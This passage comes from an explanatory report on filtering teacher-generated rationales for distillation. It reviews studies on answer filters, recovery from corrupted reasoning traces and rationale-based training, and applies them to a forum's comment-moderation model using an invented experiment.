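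The unfiltered set had more than twice as many traces and included harder problems and wrong answers, and the comparison cannot show which of these differences explains the result. The filter removed many long traces on difficult problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. Training on a random 421 of the 1,000 traces would have controlled for quantity. Another experiment in the paper suggests that quantity matters little, since a different model scored 50.0% on an older competition after training on 200 examples and 52.5% after training on 1,000.

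The test is also very small. Each competition has 30 problems, so the gaps are two problems on AIME25 and six on HMMT25. The untrained model's scores closely match those of Qwen3-4B-Thinking in the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem. The full method scored 32.7% on HMMT25 in those results, compared with 53.3% in this test. If the model is the same, the two measurements differ by as much as the supposed effect of filtering. Training on the full set also left the model well below its original 73.3% on AIME25, so neither set improved its accuracy there.

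### Answer filters against a random half

The best-controlled evidence against answer filtering comes from Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, which describes the OpenThoughts datasets. For each subject, they had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers, applied a filter and drew 31,600 of the answers that passed. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on these. The control was a random 31,600 of the original answers. Some of the results for maths training data were:

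| Filter | Examples | Score on maths tests | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63,200 | 65.6 | 41.9 |
| Random half | 31,600 | 64.8 | 41.6 |
| Shortest answers | 31,600 | 63.7 | 41.1 |
| Approved by a GPT model | 31,600 | 61.4 | 40.0 |

No filter beat the random half for maths. Some filters gave the best results for code and science, but using every answer worked about as well, so Guha and colleagues left filtering out of their final recipe. The number of answers can't explain why the verified answers did worse than the random half. The difficulty of the problems might explain it, because a verifier is likely to reject more answers to hard problems, including some correct ones. Guha and colleagues' experiments with selecting questions are consistent with this explanation. Keeping questions that a model rated as difficult, or that drew long responses, improved average results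 by about 4% for maths and 6% for code over random selection.

These results apply to a strong teacher and to tests of final answers. If DeepSeek-R1 made few serious mistakes, filtering could not have helped much. The study did not measure whether training on verified answers made the student's reasoning sounder.

### Recovering from corrupted reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) took correct solutions to school maths problems and used a program to insert a mistake, such as a wrong operator, and carry it through the later steps. They varied the kind of error, its position, the share of corrupted solutions and whether the final answer was also wrong. This produced 361 versions of the training data, including one uncorrupted version.

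The student was OLMo 2 1B, a very small model. Its accuracy, measured as the share of problems it got right in at least one of two attempts, fell from 43.6% after training on correct solutions to an average of 13.8% after training on solutions that were all corrupted. The problems stayed the same, so their number and difficulty don't explain the drop.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding the student for correct final answers. Accuracy rose to about 60% regardless of how much of the earlier training data they had corrupted, and the worst version ended only 1.8 points below the uncorrupted one. Starting from eight three-line examples with wrong sums gave 69.3%, while reinforcement learning with no examples gave 35.0%. The examples may have helped partly by teaching the exact answer format that the scoring program required.

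This is good evidence that later training can repair accuracy, but it covers only one small model and one dataset. The repair also needed correct answers to 7,473 problems, and the forum has trusted labels only for comments that moderators have ruled on. The reward did not check the reasoning, and Yu and colleagues found that in that case the reasoning may have little effect on the answer.

### Whether to train on rationales at all

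The forum should check whether rationales help its student model before it improves its filter. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA 2 7B on 18 datasets, with and without GPT-3.5 rationales that had passed an outcome filter. Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four maths datasets, but lowered it on 11 of the 18. They still hurt performance on some tasks when the researchers used other student models and stronger teacher models.

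Rationales helped most where training on labels alone worked badly. The researchers fitted a line to this relationship:

change in accuracy = 0.673 − 0.803 × accuracy with labels only

The 0.803 has a plus sign in the paper, but that would predict a gain on every dataset. With a minus sign, the break-even point is about 84%. If the forum's student reached 90% with labels alone, the line would predict a loss of about 5 points from adding rationales. This is only a rough guide from an old model, and part of the pattern is unavoidable because an already accurate student has little room to improve.

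Rationales improved the student's calibration on 12 of the 18 datasets, more often than they improved its accuracy. Where they helped most, they cut the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 0.51 to 0.06. A forum that sends moderators the comments its model is unsure about might accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for better calibration.

To find out why accuracy fell, Zhu and colleagues replaced the rationales with blank sequences of the same length. Accuracy returned to about the level of label-only training, so the content of the rationales had caused the harm. They then examined 100 questions that only the student trained on rationales got wrong. Its reasoning was illogical in 57, missed the point in 18, merely restated the question in 23, and contradicted its answer in 2. The outcome filter had not stopped the student from learning to imitate the form of reasoning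 without the substance.

### Difficult and rare cases

Filters remove difficult cases even when nobody intends them to. In the earlier example with 18,000 easy comments and 2,000 hard ones, discarding rejected rationales leaves 15,570 easy comments and 750 hard ones, so the share of hard comments falls from 10% to 4.6%. Rare categories can disappear in the same way, as probably happened at the strictest threshold in the patent study.

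A correct-answer filter also limits a dataset to problems that the teacher can solve. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), a project on mathematical proofs, that limit was 768 problems. Keeping every correct solution also biases the dataset toward easy problems. In *SPARQ* (2025), Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues had a model attempt each problem 16 times and kept all the successes. A problem the model solves 90% of the time contributes about 14 solutions, while one it solves 10% of the time contributes one or two. Removing many of the solutions to easy problems helped when the training set was small but hurt when it was large, so there is no fixed rule for correcting the balance.

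The forum can separate these effects by training the same student on four sets. In this invented example, moderators have labelled the test comments, of which 10% are hard:

| Training set | Size | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20,000 | 94% | 60% | 90.6% |
| Filtered | 16,320 | 95% | 52% | 90.7% |
| Random subset | 16,320 | 93% | 59% | 89.6% |
| Random subset with the filtered set's mix of easy and hard | 16,320 | 94% | 50% | 89.6% |

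The filtered set beats the random subset of equal size by 1.1 points overall but does 7 points worse on hard comments. The last row shows that this loss comes from the change in the mix of easy and hard comments, which lowered the score on hard comments by 9 points. Compared with a set that has the same mix, the filtered set scores 1 point higher on easy comments and 2 points higher on hard ones, because the bad rationales were removed. The forum should therefore keep the filter but put hard comments back, with rationales that moderators have written or corrected.

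The forum should train on each set several times, using a new random subset and the same number of training steps each time. It also needs plenty of hard test comments, because with only 200 of them a 7-point gap could be chance. Moderators' disagreements and unstable labels can help identify which comments are hard.

### What accuracy leaves open

The corrupted maths solutions give the clearest reason not to judge rationales by the student's accuracy. Before reinforcement learning, wrong reasoning with a correct answer did less damage than correct reasoning with a wrong answer. After reinforcement learning, students first trained on entirely corrupted reasoning were about as accurate as those first trained on correct solutions, so final accuracy alone could not show which students had learned from sound rationales.

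If the forum tests its student on labels from the same teacher, a student that has learned the teacher's bias against certain usernames will score higher on accuracy than one that ignores usernames. Testing on moderators' labels avoids this problem but still measures only whether the student's labels are correct. To learn whether its explanations are sound or faithful, the forum has to repeat the hand checks and the intervention tests on the student.
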